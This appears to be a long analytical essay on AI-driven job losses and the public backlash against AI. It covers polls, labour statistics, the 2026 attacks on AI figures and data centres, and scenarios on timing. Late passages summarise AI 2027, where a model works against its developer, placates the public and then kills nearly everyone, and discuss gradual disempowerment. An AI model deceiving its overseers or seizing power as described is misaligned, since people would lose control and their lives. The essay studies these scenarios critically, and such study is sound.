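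*The Coming AI Backlash*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article by Magistro and her colleagues, suggests why voters might respond to AI by wanting to restrict immigration. Governments can protect workers from foreign competitors even if they can't protect them from machines, and it is easier to be angry at people than at technological progress. Magistro and her colleagues argue that the policy would backfire, because a shortage of workers makes automation more profitable. If they are right, these voters are "irrational" in the sense that they are mistaken about the remedy. But Substituters also support taxing automation, which addresses their fear directly.

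In the same 2023 survey, people rated possible responses to job losses from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). Retraining had the highest average overall, at about 4, and regulating AI came second. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2. Among Republicans, however, limits on immigration averaged 4.0, higher than any other option.

Some evidence suggests that the popular policies could reduce a backlash. The article cites research by Yotam Margalit on elections under President George W. Bush, which found that the governing party did better in counties where more of the laid-off workers qualified for retraining. The finding is based on actual votes, but those workers had other jobs to retrain for.

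The partisan pattern may already have changed. Magistro told Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* that Complementers tend to be liberal and Substituters conservative. But in September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions differ, since AI has risks besides unemployment, and the change of president may also matter, because Donald Trump has embraced AI. Researchers at Annenberg were struck by how little the parties disagreed about AI. Politicians in either party could probably still take up the cause, because attitudes are so unsettled.

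### What happens when people read about automation

Experiments are better than polls at separating cause from effect, because researchers decide at random who reads about automation.

*No Rage Against the Machines*, an early paper by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, describes three survey experiments on American workers. Reading about automation convinced them that it threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. But in a study by Nicole Wu, which Magistro and her colleagues cite, Republicans became more hostile to immigrants and Democrats turned against trade after reading that robots threatened jobs.

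A much larger experiment tested whether politicians could use the issue to mobilise people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, and others read nothing. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote AI, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, gave reasons, and could support one of three petitions.

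Among people who read none of the statements, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added to or subtracted from these shares.

| Statement | Wants intervention | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
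| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant effect |

A warning about job losses made people more likely to want government action, but no more likely to say they would sign a petition. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing opinions. Optimists became more worried after reading about job losses, and pessimists less worried after reading about new jobs.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that AI is a poor issue for politicians who want to divide voters, partly because nobody knows who will gain or lose from it. This may be true only while that uncertainty lasts. The statements did increase polarisation among people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI, people who were not in work, education or training, and people over 65. If AI put many more people out of work, the average response could start to look like the response of these groups.

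When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in the policies people wanted. But one speech is a much weaker treatment than losing a job or hearing every week that a neighbour has lost one.

People may respond differently when AI threatens their own occupation. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of AI doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected their support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A government that offered these workers only money might therefore leave them dissatisfied.

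### The gap between answers and action

Battiston and colleagues also measured whether people acted on their stated intentions. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one when they got the link at the end of the survey. Some people may not have signed because they were tired of the survey. But signing a petition is quick and legal, so the gap between intention and action is probably much larger for strikes or riots. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one.

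People are also bad at predicting how they would react to something that hasn't happened to them. A pollster who visited Marienthal in 1928 would have met experienced strikers, and might well have predicted a revolt if the factory closed. People may also lower their demands as the threat gets closer. In Jacobs's survey, workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept a smaller guaranteed income to leave that job, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. He notes that the cause could run the other way, since pessimistic people might both expect less and fear more.

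Another problem with polls on support for violence is that some people click on answers without reading the question. Suppose that 2% of people really support violence, and that 10% of respondents choose "yes" or "no" at random. Out of 1,000 people, 18 of the 900 careful ones would say yes, as would about 50 of the 100 careless ones. The poll would show 6.8% support, more than three times the true figure. In a poll on regulation with true support of 66%, the same carelessness would only lower the result to 64.4%.

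Careless answers are common enough to affect survey results. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, about 23% of people made four or more mistakes when answering questions about a statement they had just read, even though they could go back and check it. In 2022, the political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues found that typical estimates of Americans' support for partisan violence fell from 18.5% to 2.9% when they used clearer questions and allowed for inattentive respondents.

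Even accurate polls would miss most of the people who might commit violence, because there are so few of them. If one American adult in a thousand were ready to attack a data centre, that would be more than 250,000 people, but a poll of 2,000 adults would include about two of them.

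## Jobs, protest and violence in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, AI had not eliminated enough jobs in the United States to raise unemployment. A few people had attacked AI companies and a politician who supported a data centre, but there is little sign that they did so because they had lost their jobs.

### American jobs at the end of 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks fell by 623,000 over the year, to 1.9 million. A wave of layoffs would probably have raised that number.

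The unemployment rate makes the job market look somewhat better than it is, because it counts only people who are looking for work. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. If those people had stayed and looked for work without success, the rate would be about 4.6%, close to its level a year earlier. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job but had not looked for one recently or could not start one. Counting them as unemployed would raise the November rate from 4.0% to about 7%.

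Economists disagree about how worrying this is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add more than 80,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the figures "awesomely strong" because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), noted that job growth over the previous three months had averaged 47,000 a month. By most estimates, that is enough to keep unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero. The slow growth may therefore be due more to a shortage of workers than to a lack of jobs.

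On any of these measures, the country is far from the 10% to 20% unemployment that Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 could arrive within one to five years. Even 10% would mean about 10 million more unemployed people than in November 2026. However, the period he gave runs until 2030.

Wages could also fall while people keep their jobs, as they do in several economic models of AI. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so the average worker got slightly poorer. But this is weak evidence about AI, because prices have risen faster than wages in many years for other reasons.

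### Studies that find little effect so far

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay summing up 18 months of the company's research. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment had not got worse among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude, Anthropic's AI, to automate, relative to workers whose jobs contain few such tasks. McCrory didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI".

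Anthropic has an interest in reassuring the public about jobs, but also in telling investors that its products can do a great deal of paid work. It is hard to say which way this would bias McCrory, and his finding is awkward for his chief executive, Amodei. Amodei's position has also changed over time. In January 2026 he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that when AI does 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June he again warned of lasting job losses, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

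McCrory's explanation is that AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. Every occupation in the government's database includes at least one task that Claude doesn't fully handle.

I think this is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a firm has ten accountants and AI takes over 90% of their work. One accountant can now do what ten did, so all ten keep their jobs only if clients want ten times as much accounting. Amodei was counting on this kind of growth in May when he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource in total once it becomes cheaper to use. Such growth seems plausible for software, because companies want many more programs than they have, but less so for tax returns, since most people need only one a year.

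McCrory's comparison could also miss some job losses. If displaced office workers look for jobs in shops, they compete with shop workers, and unemployment may rise in both groups while the gap between them changes little. With overall unemployment at 4%, this can't have happened on a large scale yet.

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs similarly write in their forecast for 2027 that an "AI-driven layoff wave" has not arrived (quoted in Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). They expect companies to keep hiring and firing few people through 2027, and AI to displace more workers in the years after that. They also warn that in past recessions, employment in routine occupations dropped sharply, especially after a productivity boom, and didn't recover. If AI works the same way, its full effect on jobs may not be visible until the next recession.

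### Harm that the unemployment rate could miss

Some evidence supports the other side. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. Between January and October 2026, employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts, about 20% of the total. The only reason they cited for more cuts was economic conditions, with 130,531.

These numbers are small for a country with about 166 million people in work. In normal times, roughly 1.5 million employed Americans become unemployed each month. The cuts that employers blamed on AI averaged about 12,000 a month. If cuts continued at that rate and each displaced worker took two years to find work, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. The cuts aren't obviously accelerating either, since employers attributed only 1,265 to AI in October.

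The count could be too high or too low. Kate Fortmueller, who studies labour in film and television, suspects that chief executives use AI as a "boogey-man" to justify cuts they wanted to make anyway. But the count would also miss any company that replaces people with software without announcing it, or that stops hiring instead of cutting jobs.

AI may at first do most of its damage by slowing hiring. At normal rates of job loss and hiring, unemployment settles at 3.8% and the average search takes a little over four months. If both rates halve, unemployment stays at 3.8%, because half as many people lose jobs but job seekers take twice as long to find work. In this second economy, which resembles the "low-hire, low-fire" economy that Goldman Sachs describes, people with secure jobs are better off and new graduates are much worse off.

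There is some direct evidence that young people have suffered. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University examined payroll records up to mid-2025 and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such fall. Companies may have had other reasons to stop recruiting juniors, such as having hired too many during the pandemic, and the records don't show how much of the fall AI caused.

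This finding is compatible with McCrory's. Official statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so a comparison of unemployment by occupation leaves out a graduate who trained as a programmer but has never had a job. McCrory's results are therefore good evidence that experienced workers in exposed jobs haven't been losing them unusually often, but much weaker evidence that young people can get hired into those jobs.

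The labour left is more pessimistic. *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, from the magazine *In These Times*, argues that AI is already a disaster for workers whether or not the technology succeeds. To earn a normal return on their investments, AI companies would need roughly $3 trillion a year in revenue by 2030, nearly a fifth of what American employers now pay all their workers. If customers pay for this by replacing staff, many people lose their jobs. If they don't, the investment boom collapses and may cause a recession, which also puts people out of work.

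This prediction is uncertain, since AI revenue could come partly from new products instead of from wages. But the danger of a bust deserves attention because spending on AI currently creates jobs. Rainey credits it with helping American manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, when total employment fell. A collapse in AI investment would remove such jobs just as employers elsewhere were trying to save money, and those employers would have software that could do more of the work than in any earlier recession.

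### Strikes, protests and sabotage

Workers have gone on strike over AI, but mostly before it took their jobs. American video-game performers struck for almost a year from July 2024, largely to stop studios from using AI copies of their voices and movements without permission or payment. They had a union, and the studios still needed them to record the next game. Resource mobilisation theory suggests that workers in this position would strike first.

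Other protesters object to the technology itself. Stop AI, a group formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, wants to ban the development of artificial general intelligence. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In November 2025, lawyers defending members of the group had a subpoena delivered to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a public event.

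Late that year, according to one of Stop AI's leaders, a founder of the group punched him during a disagreement. The group expelled the founder, who disappeared a few days later. Its members then warned OpenAI and the police that he might attack the company. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack came. Organisations can make unrest more likely by bringing angry people together, but their members can also notice and report someone who seems dangerous, as they did here, whereas a person who becomes angry alone has no group to do this.

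Protests against data centres draw on a wider range of complaints, including electricity prices and water use as well as jobs. Demonstrators gathered at the Pennsylvania Capitol in October 2026, for example, and data centres were then an issue in many local races in the November elections. Most of this backlash took place through ordinary politics, and it happened while unemployment was falling.

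Clear cases of workers sabotaging AI are harder to find. The nearest thing in scale is a fire in April 2026 that destroyed much of the stock in a distribution centre in Ontario, California, and caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Federal prosecutors allege that a warehouse worker started it while filming himself complaining about his pay. Warehouse work is highly exposed to automation, but the worker didn't mention AI, so this looks like a dispute over wages, much like the miners' burning of pit-head machinery in the 1740s.

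### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly after midnight on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor. The attacker left a note under the doormat that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had backed a data centre in his district less than a week earlier. Residents had been protesting about its effects on the neighbourhood and the environment.

jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) adds a useful detail about the dispute. At a planning meeting, Gibson told the audience that the project would probably create 300 jobs over three years, and people went on booing. Whoever fired the shots was attacking a supporter of a project that promised local jobs. The attacker might still have feared that AI would destroy more jobs elsewhere, but nothing in the note suggests it.

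Four days later, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's property in San Francisco. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw it at 3:37 a.m. and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found kerosene and incendiary devices. Nobody was hurt.

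He also had a three-part document that listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives and investors. Its second part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". In the affidavit, Villalobos describes Moreno-Gama's opposition to AI and its supposed danger to humanity but doesn't mention unemployment. The full document might include other complaints, because an affidavit contains only enough to justify an arrest. But according to jasmi.news, Moreno-Gama's earlier online writing was also about extinction, and about executives he accused of gambling with other people's lives.

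Federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs. The first charge carries 5 to 20 years in prison and the second up to 10, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The office said it would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. He also faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

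His public defender, by contrast, calls the case "a property crime at best" and blames an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, but a phone call to a hotel is weak evidence of an organised group. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

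If the defence is right about the psychosis, the case is even weaker evidence of how the public will respond to AI. It is still relevant, because people with delusions often take their themes from what people around them talk about. More talk of AI as a threat could therefore lead to more attacks on AI companies, even if the number of people with delusions stays the same.

Two days after the firebombing, someone allegedly fired a shot towards the same property. Police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, on suspicion of negligent discharge of a gun. Their motive, if they had one, is unclear.

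These incidents show that opposition to AI can turn violent even when nearly everyone who wants a job has one, which should surprise anyone who expects unrest to begin with mass unemployment. None of them is clear evidence about displaced workers.

### Harm without a culprit

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, offers a broader explanation. Most research on AI and terrorism asks how terrorists might use AI. He asks instead how AI could give people reasons for violence, and sorts those reasons into three kinds of grievance:

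- **Economic order.** People lose work or status, see the profits go to a few companies, or live beside a data centre that raises their electricity prices.
- **State and institutional power.** People think the government is failing to control AI, or is using it against them through surveillance and war. He also puts fear of human extinction here, because those who hold it believe that institutions will not act in time.
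- **Social and personal fabric.** AI weakens people's communities and identities, or injures someone they love. An example is a child's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

Veilleux-Lepage thinks an "accountability gap" connects them. AI often spreads a decision over so many people and systems that nobody seems to have made it. An algorithm might refuse someone's claim for benefits because of choices engineers made months earlier. The claimant then has no obvious person to be angry with. He thinks such people may attack whoever or whatever is most visible, such as an executive, a local politician or a data centre. If executives hire bodyguards, attackers may move on to researchers or power lines.

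He adds that AI is spreading faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can adapt. People who see no legitimate remedy are more likely to consider violence.

The cases from April fit his three categories reasonably well, but they fit the accountability gap badly.

| Incident | Apparent grievance | Kind of grievance | Was there an obvious culprit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting in Indianapolis | A local data centre | Economic order | Yes, the councillor had publicly backed it |
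| Firebombing in San Francisco | Human extinction | State and institutional power | Yes, the target runs a leading AI company |
| Warehouse fire in Ontario | Low pay | Economic order, but not about AI | Yes, the worker's employer |
| Shot near Altman's home | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Altman does direct the development of advanced AI, and Gibson did support the data centre, so neither attacker had to settle for a substitute because the responsible person was impossible to find. Veilleux-Lepage could answer that thousands of people share responsibility for AI and that Altman is merely the most famous of them. But then almost any target would count as evidence for the gap, because a responsible target could be called the visible face of the system and any other target a substitute. A proper test would compare harms that have a clear author with similar harms that don't, to see which lead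 to more violence.

Older evidence suggests that harms usually lead to less unrest when no one is clearly to blame. The villagers of Marienthal mostly gave up, and European protesters reacted much more to spending cuts than to rising unemployment. Veilleux-Lepage expects people to redirect their anger when there is no culprit, but the anger may more often fade. Both could be true of different people. Most might blame bad luck and stay at home, while a very small number blame the nearest data centre and become a concern for terrorism researchers.

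The accountability gap is wider when companies stop hiring than when they announce layoffs, because a graduate who gets no replies can't tell whether software, the economy or a weak CV is responsible. In 2026, American companies have mostly cut hiring rather than increased layoffs. If the gap does cause violence, it would more likely come from young people who can't get a first job than from workers in a mass layoff. If it makes people resigned instead, AI could do a lot of damage to young people's careers before large protests begin.

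Veilleux-Lepage anticipates a more basic objection: grievances about AI are very common, but attacks are very rare. Gallup found that 27% of American workers, or about 45 million people, worry that technology could make their job obsolete, and none of the incidents above clearly involved one of them acting on that fear. He replies that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient, and that he isn't trying to predict how many attacks there will be. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that police can use his framework to decide which places and people to protect, not to predict whether the run-up to a singularity will be violent.

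He also warns against treating critics of AI as potential terrorists. Most have ordinary political complaints, and government surveillance would confirm their suspicion that nobody was willing to listen.

### Fear of losing a job

If mass unemployment comes, most people will have heard predictions of it for years, and they might react to those predictions before it happens.

The theory of opportunity cost suggests that this reaction will be fairly mild. An accountant who earns $80,000 and sees an even chance of losing the job to AI within the next few days, with no prospect of another, still has about $40,000 in expected wages over the next year to lose by going to prison. An accountant who has already lost the job has no wages to lose. Fear of losing a job reduces what people give up by rebelling only in proportion to how certain they are of losing it, and most workers are far from certain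 that AI will replace them in particular.

Workers can organise more effectively while they still have jobs, because they can strike. The video-game performers struck at about the right time. If they had waited until studios no longer needed human voices, a strike would have given them no leverage.

The distinction between expected and actual loss is less clear for students. Someone halfway through a law degree who becomes convinced that AI will do lawyers' work hasn't lost a job, but as soon as they believe this, they lose the future they were planning and paying for, whether or not the belief is true. According to jasmi.news, young Americans already hear that AI is the reason they can't get a job, and that they may never get one. Under Ted Gurr's theory of relative deprivation, their disappointment would already count as a grievance, several years before it could appear in the employment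 figures.

People can become violent over harm that hasn't happened. In 2020, attackers destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts in Britain, where a false theory linked 5G signals to COVID-19. The man accused of attacking Altman's home apparently feared that AI would cause human extinction. Fear of unemployment is more widespread than either belief and has better evidence behind it, but it is also less extreme. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone can persuade himself that almost anything is justified to stop it, and it would be much harder to reason that way about losing a career.

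So far, fear of unemployment has led to strikes by organised workers and contributed to votes against data centres, but it has not caused mass unrest. The fear rose during a year when the unemployment rate fell, so the two need not move together. Goldman Sachs's warning about recessions suggests how mass unrest could start. In a deep recession, millions of people who had heard for years that machines would take their jobs might lose them within months, and they would blame AI whether or not it was the main cause.

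Public fear of job losses could also prevent some of them. Cameron describes an analysis by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek that contrasts a "runaway scenario" of widespread displacement with one in which regulation and public scepticism slow AI adoption, and the effects on the labour market stay manageable.

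## Scenarios and the question of timing

AI improved quickly in 2026 while American unemployment fell. This counts somewhat against the claim about a dangerous run-up, which assumes a long period after machines have taken most people's work but before a singularity. Such a period may never come, depending on whether mass unemployment arrives long before superhuman AI (AI that does nearly all mental work better than the best people), at about the same time, or afterwards.

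### Three orders of events

In Vernor Vinge's account, mass unemployment comes before the singularity. If it came decades before, the politics would look fairly familiar. Employers and governments would still need a lot of people, several elections would pass, and the young could avoid doomed trades, as many did during the long decline of handloom weaving. Unrest would probably come in bursts, mostly during recessions.

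If mass unemployment and superhuman AI arrive within a few years of each other, far more people lose their jobs at once. They still remember their salaries, they blame the same handful of companies, and their government hasn't had time to set up anything better than ordinary unemployment benefits. Theories that explain revolt by disappointed expectations predict the most unrest in this case.

Superhuman AI could arrive before mass unemployment, while most people still have jobs. Holden Karnofsky considers this a solid possibility. In that case, before the AI arrived, people could revolt only over limited job losses or over what they expected to happen. Afterwards they would face whoever controls the AI, or the AI itself if nobody does, and past revolts are a poor guide to how that would go.

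*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) divides expert opinion into three groups. One group thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain overwhelming power. Another thinks humanity will lose control of it. Both expect very fast progress once AI automates AI research, and some forecasts put superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029. The third group, whose views are more varied, thinks AI will replace people in much of their work without upsetting the balance of military power or ending civilisation, and generally expects slower progress.

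The claim that mass unemployment and unrest will precede a singularity combines the slow progress expected by this last group with the singularity expected by the others. Nothing rules this out, but anyone who holds this view has to explain why AI would take most jobs decades before it automated its own improvement.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has published the best recent evidence on the speed of AI progress. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on scores on a broad index of capabilities, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to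 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). However, the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

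Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, provide a schedule to compare with these figures. They assume that better algorithms supply about half of AI progress and more computing power supplies the other half. If AI multiplies the pace of work on algorithms by m, and computing power grows at its usual rate, total progress speeds up by a factor of

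(m + 1)/2

METR's headline estimate of 2 then implies that m = 3 if AI caused the whole acceleration, or about 2.6 if it caused 80%. The story reaches m = 3 in January 2027, so Mowshowitz (2026) has some reason to say, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that progress is several months ahead of the story. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, m is at most 1.8, and progress roughly matches the story's schedule.

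Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The word "naive" matters because research could hit a bottleneck or the estimate could be wrong. Even so, two decades of slow progress after 2026 would now be a surprising change of direction.

### Unemployment forecasts are much less dramatic

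Forecasts range from Peter McCrory's prediction that AI will cause no noticeable rise in unemployment by mid-2027 to Dario Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 20% by 2030. In February 2026 Citrini Research, which publishes a finance newsletter, alarmed investors with a story, ending in June 2028, in which AI agents replace programmers, financial advisers and middle managers. Fortune (2026) reports that in the story unemployment passes 10%, well-paid borrowers default on their mortgages and the stock market falls by 38%. The story also has protesters setting up an "Occupy Silicon Valley" camp outside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic.

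At least four workers in five still have jobs in all of these cases. If the faster forecasts of AI capability are also right, superhuman AI will arrive before most jobs have gone. Combining forecasts like this is risky, because economists who forecast unemployment mostly don't assume superintelligence is coming. But there are reasons to think the gap between capability and job losses is real. METR's evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers, whereas most jobs include some tasks without them, and robots still can't do much manual work.

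A company may also keep its best models to itself. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses them to speed up its own research, and government advisers notice that they therefore have some time before any job losses. By the time the public hears about the strongest model, it is already better than any human at AI research.

### A timeline with delays

Suppose a fraction d of the workforce loses its jobs to AI each year and never finds others. After losing a job, a person takes two years to become part of an organised movement. Once 5% of the workforce belongs to the movement, the government gives in, but its new policy takes another two years to have any effect. The policy then arrives

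5%/d + 4 years

after the job losses begin, by which time 5% + 4d of the workforce has lost its jobs.

These delays are guesses, but they aren't implausibly long. The Great Reform Act followed the Swing riots by about two years, and Britain's referendum on the European Union came six years after the spending cuts began.

| Order of events | Displaced each year | Superhuman AI arrives | Policy takes effect | Displaced by then |
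|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment long before | 1% | After 20 years | After 9 years | 9% |
| Both within a few years | 5% | After 4 years | After 5 years | 25% |
| Superhuman AI first | 20% | 1 year before job losses begin | After 4¼ years | 85% |

Faster job losses bring the policy forward only a little, because people still need time to organise and governments to act. Many more people therefore lose their jobs before the policy arrives.

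METR's estimate matters because it concerns only one of the relevant speeds. Suppose that at the old pace of progress, superhuman AI was eight years away and AI was going to displace 2.5% of workers a year. The policy would have arrived after six years, two years before superhuman AI. If AI progress and job losses both go twice as fast but politics doesn't, the policy arrives a year after superhuman AI, as the second row of the table shows.

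Governments can sometimes act much faster. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, contrasts their quick response to COVID-19 with their slow response to climate change. If the two delays in the second row added up to six months, the policy would arrive after a year and a half, with only 7.5% of workers displaced. But Barak worries that governments may see AI as more like climate change, because its harms are gradual and disputed.

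Weinberg, in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?*, suspects that the public will be less patient than this. Even among Republicans who thought tariffs would pay off, most said they would tolerate economic pain for no longer than a year, and he expects people to be no more patient about losing jobs to AI. If he is right, both rows include several years in which people have run out of patience and no help has arrived, though far fewer people are waiting in the first row.

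### How the public behaves in AI 2027

People in *AI 2027* dislike AI from early on. In late 2026, when AI has started to take some jobs and create others, 10,000 people protest in Washington. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and concentrates on beating China.

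In the scenario "AI 2027", someone leaks a memo in October 2027 saying that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. The leak causes a massive backlash, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to keep using the model, and the story splits into two endings, one for each outcome.

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Most of the public wants talks with China about a pause, but the President carries on. AI takes over much of the economy in 2028, and it manages the change so skilfully that people are happy to lose their jobs. By late 2029 most of them live on a luxurious basic income, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

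In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of "immense public pressure", so protest doesn't always fail in *AI 2027*. Humans keep control if two of the ten members change their minds, and even a weak protest movement could decide a vote that close. But the pressure comes mainly from the leaked memo. Unemployment adds to public discontent, though by itself it gets people little more than training courses.

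For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They assumed the effect of public pressure, so the story can't be evidence for it. Nor can it be evidence that the unemployed of 2028 would be content, since their contentment depends on a superintelligence trying to keep them quiet. *AI 2027* shows that superhuman AI could coherently precede mass unemployment, and its assumptions are specific enough to check, but it can't show how likely that sequence is. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later.

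Public anger has more influence in a scenario that Barak calls a "hot mess". People blame AI for large job losses, fairly or not, and the backlash slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which increases inequality. After a terrorist attack that uses AI, the American government limits the best models to national security and the companies' own research. China starts a secret programme in response, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. In this scenario, unemployment comes well before superhuman AI and helps cause a disaster, without anything like a revolution. Barak is optimistic overall and offers this as one rough possibility among many. The long chain of events makes this exact version unlikely.

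### Why revolt might get weaker

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that unemployed people would lose the power to resist, however angry they were. Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI does the work and earns the money, rulers can ignore people without losing much. If AI also does the policing and fighting, rulers no longer have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. This could happen without any AI seizing power, as companies and governments replace people one decision at a time.

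Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by comparing AI with oil. A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them than one that relies on taxing their work. Drago and Laine expect AI to give companies and governments the same incentive to neglect people. The comparison also suggests that strong institutions could prevent this, since Norway had them before it found oil and remained a democracy with generous public services after oil made it rich.

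Pensioners are another problem for both arguments. Most of them do no paid work and couldn't fight in a war, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote and because younger people expect to be old one day. Barak similarly thinks a permanent underclass isn't tenable while democracy lasts, because a majority in economic pain would force the government to act. But democracy may also rely on people whom AI can replace. He worries about AI systems in government that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if ordered to go after political opponents.

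It also doesn't follow that people would stop trying to revolt. Under the revolution constraint, even an unlikely victory is worth fighting for if people have little enough to lose. Kulveit and co-authors give a better reason to expect that revolts would fail than that none would happen.

### Jedlička's reply

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out organised conflict. In his reading, they include feedback that makes things worse, such as job losses that weaken people politically, but none that would slow the process, and people watch their own decline almost passively. Kulveit and co-authors mention revolution only in passing and assume that security forces equipped with AI will prevent it.

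Jedlička imagines a bloc of AI companies, their employees and everyone else whose income depends on AI, opposed by a bloc of people who mainly experience AI as lost work and lost independence. The second bloc might be better organised than past machine-breakers because it would include many skilled professionals. He adds that whether AI really caused a round of layoffs matters less than whether the public thinks it did.

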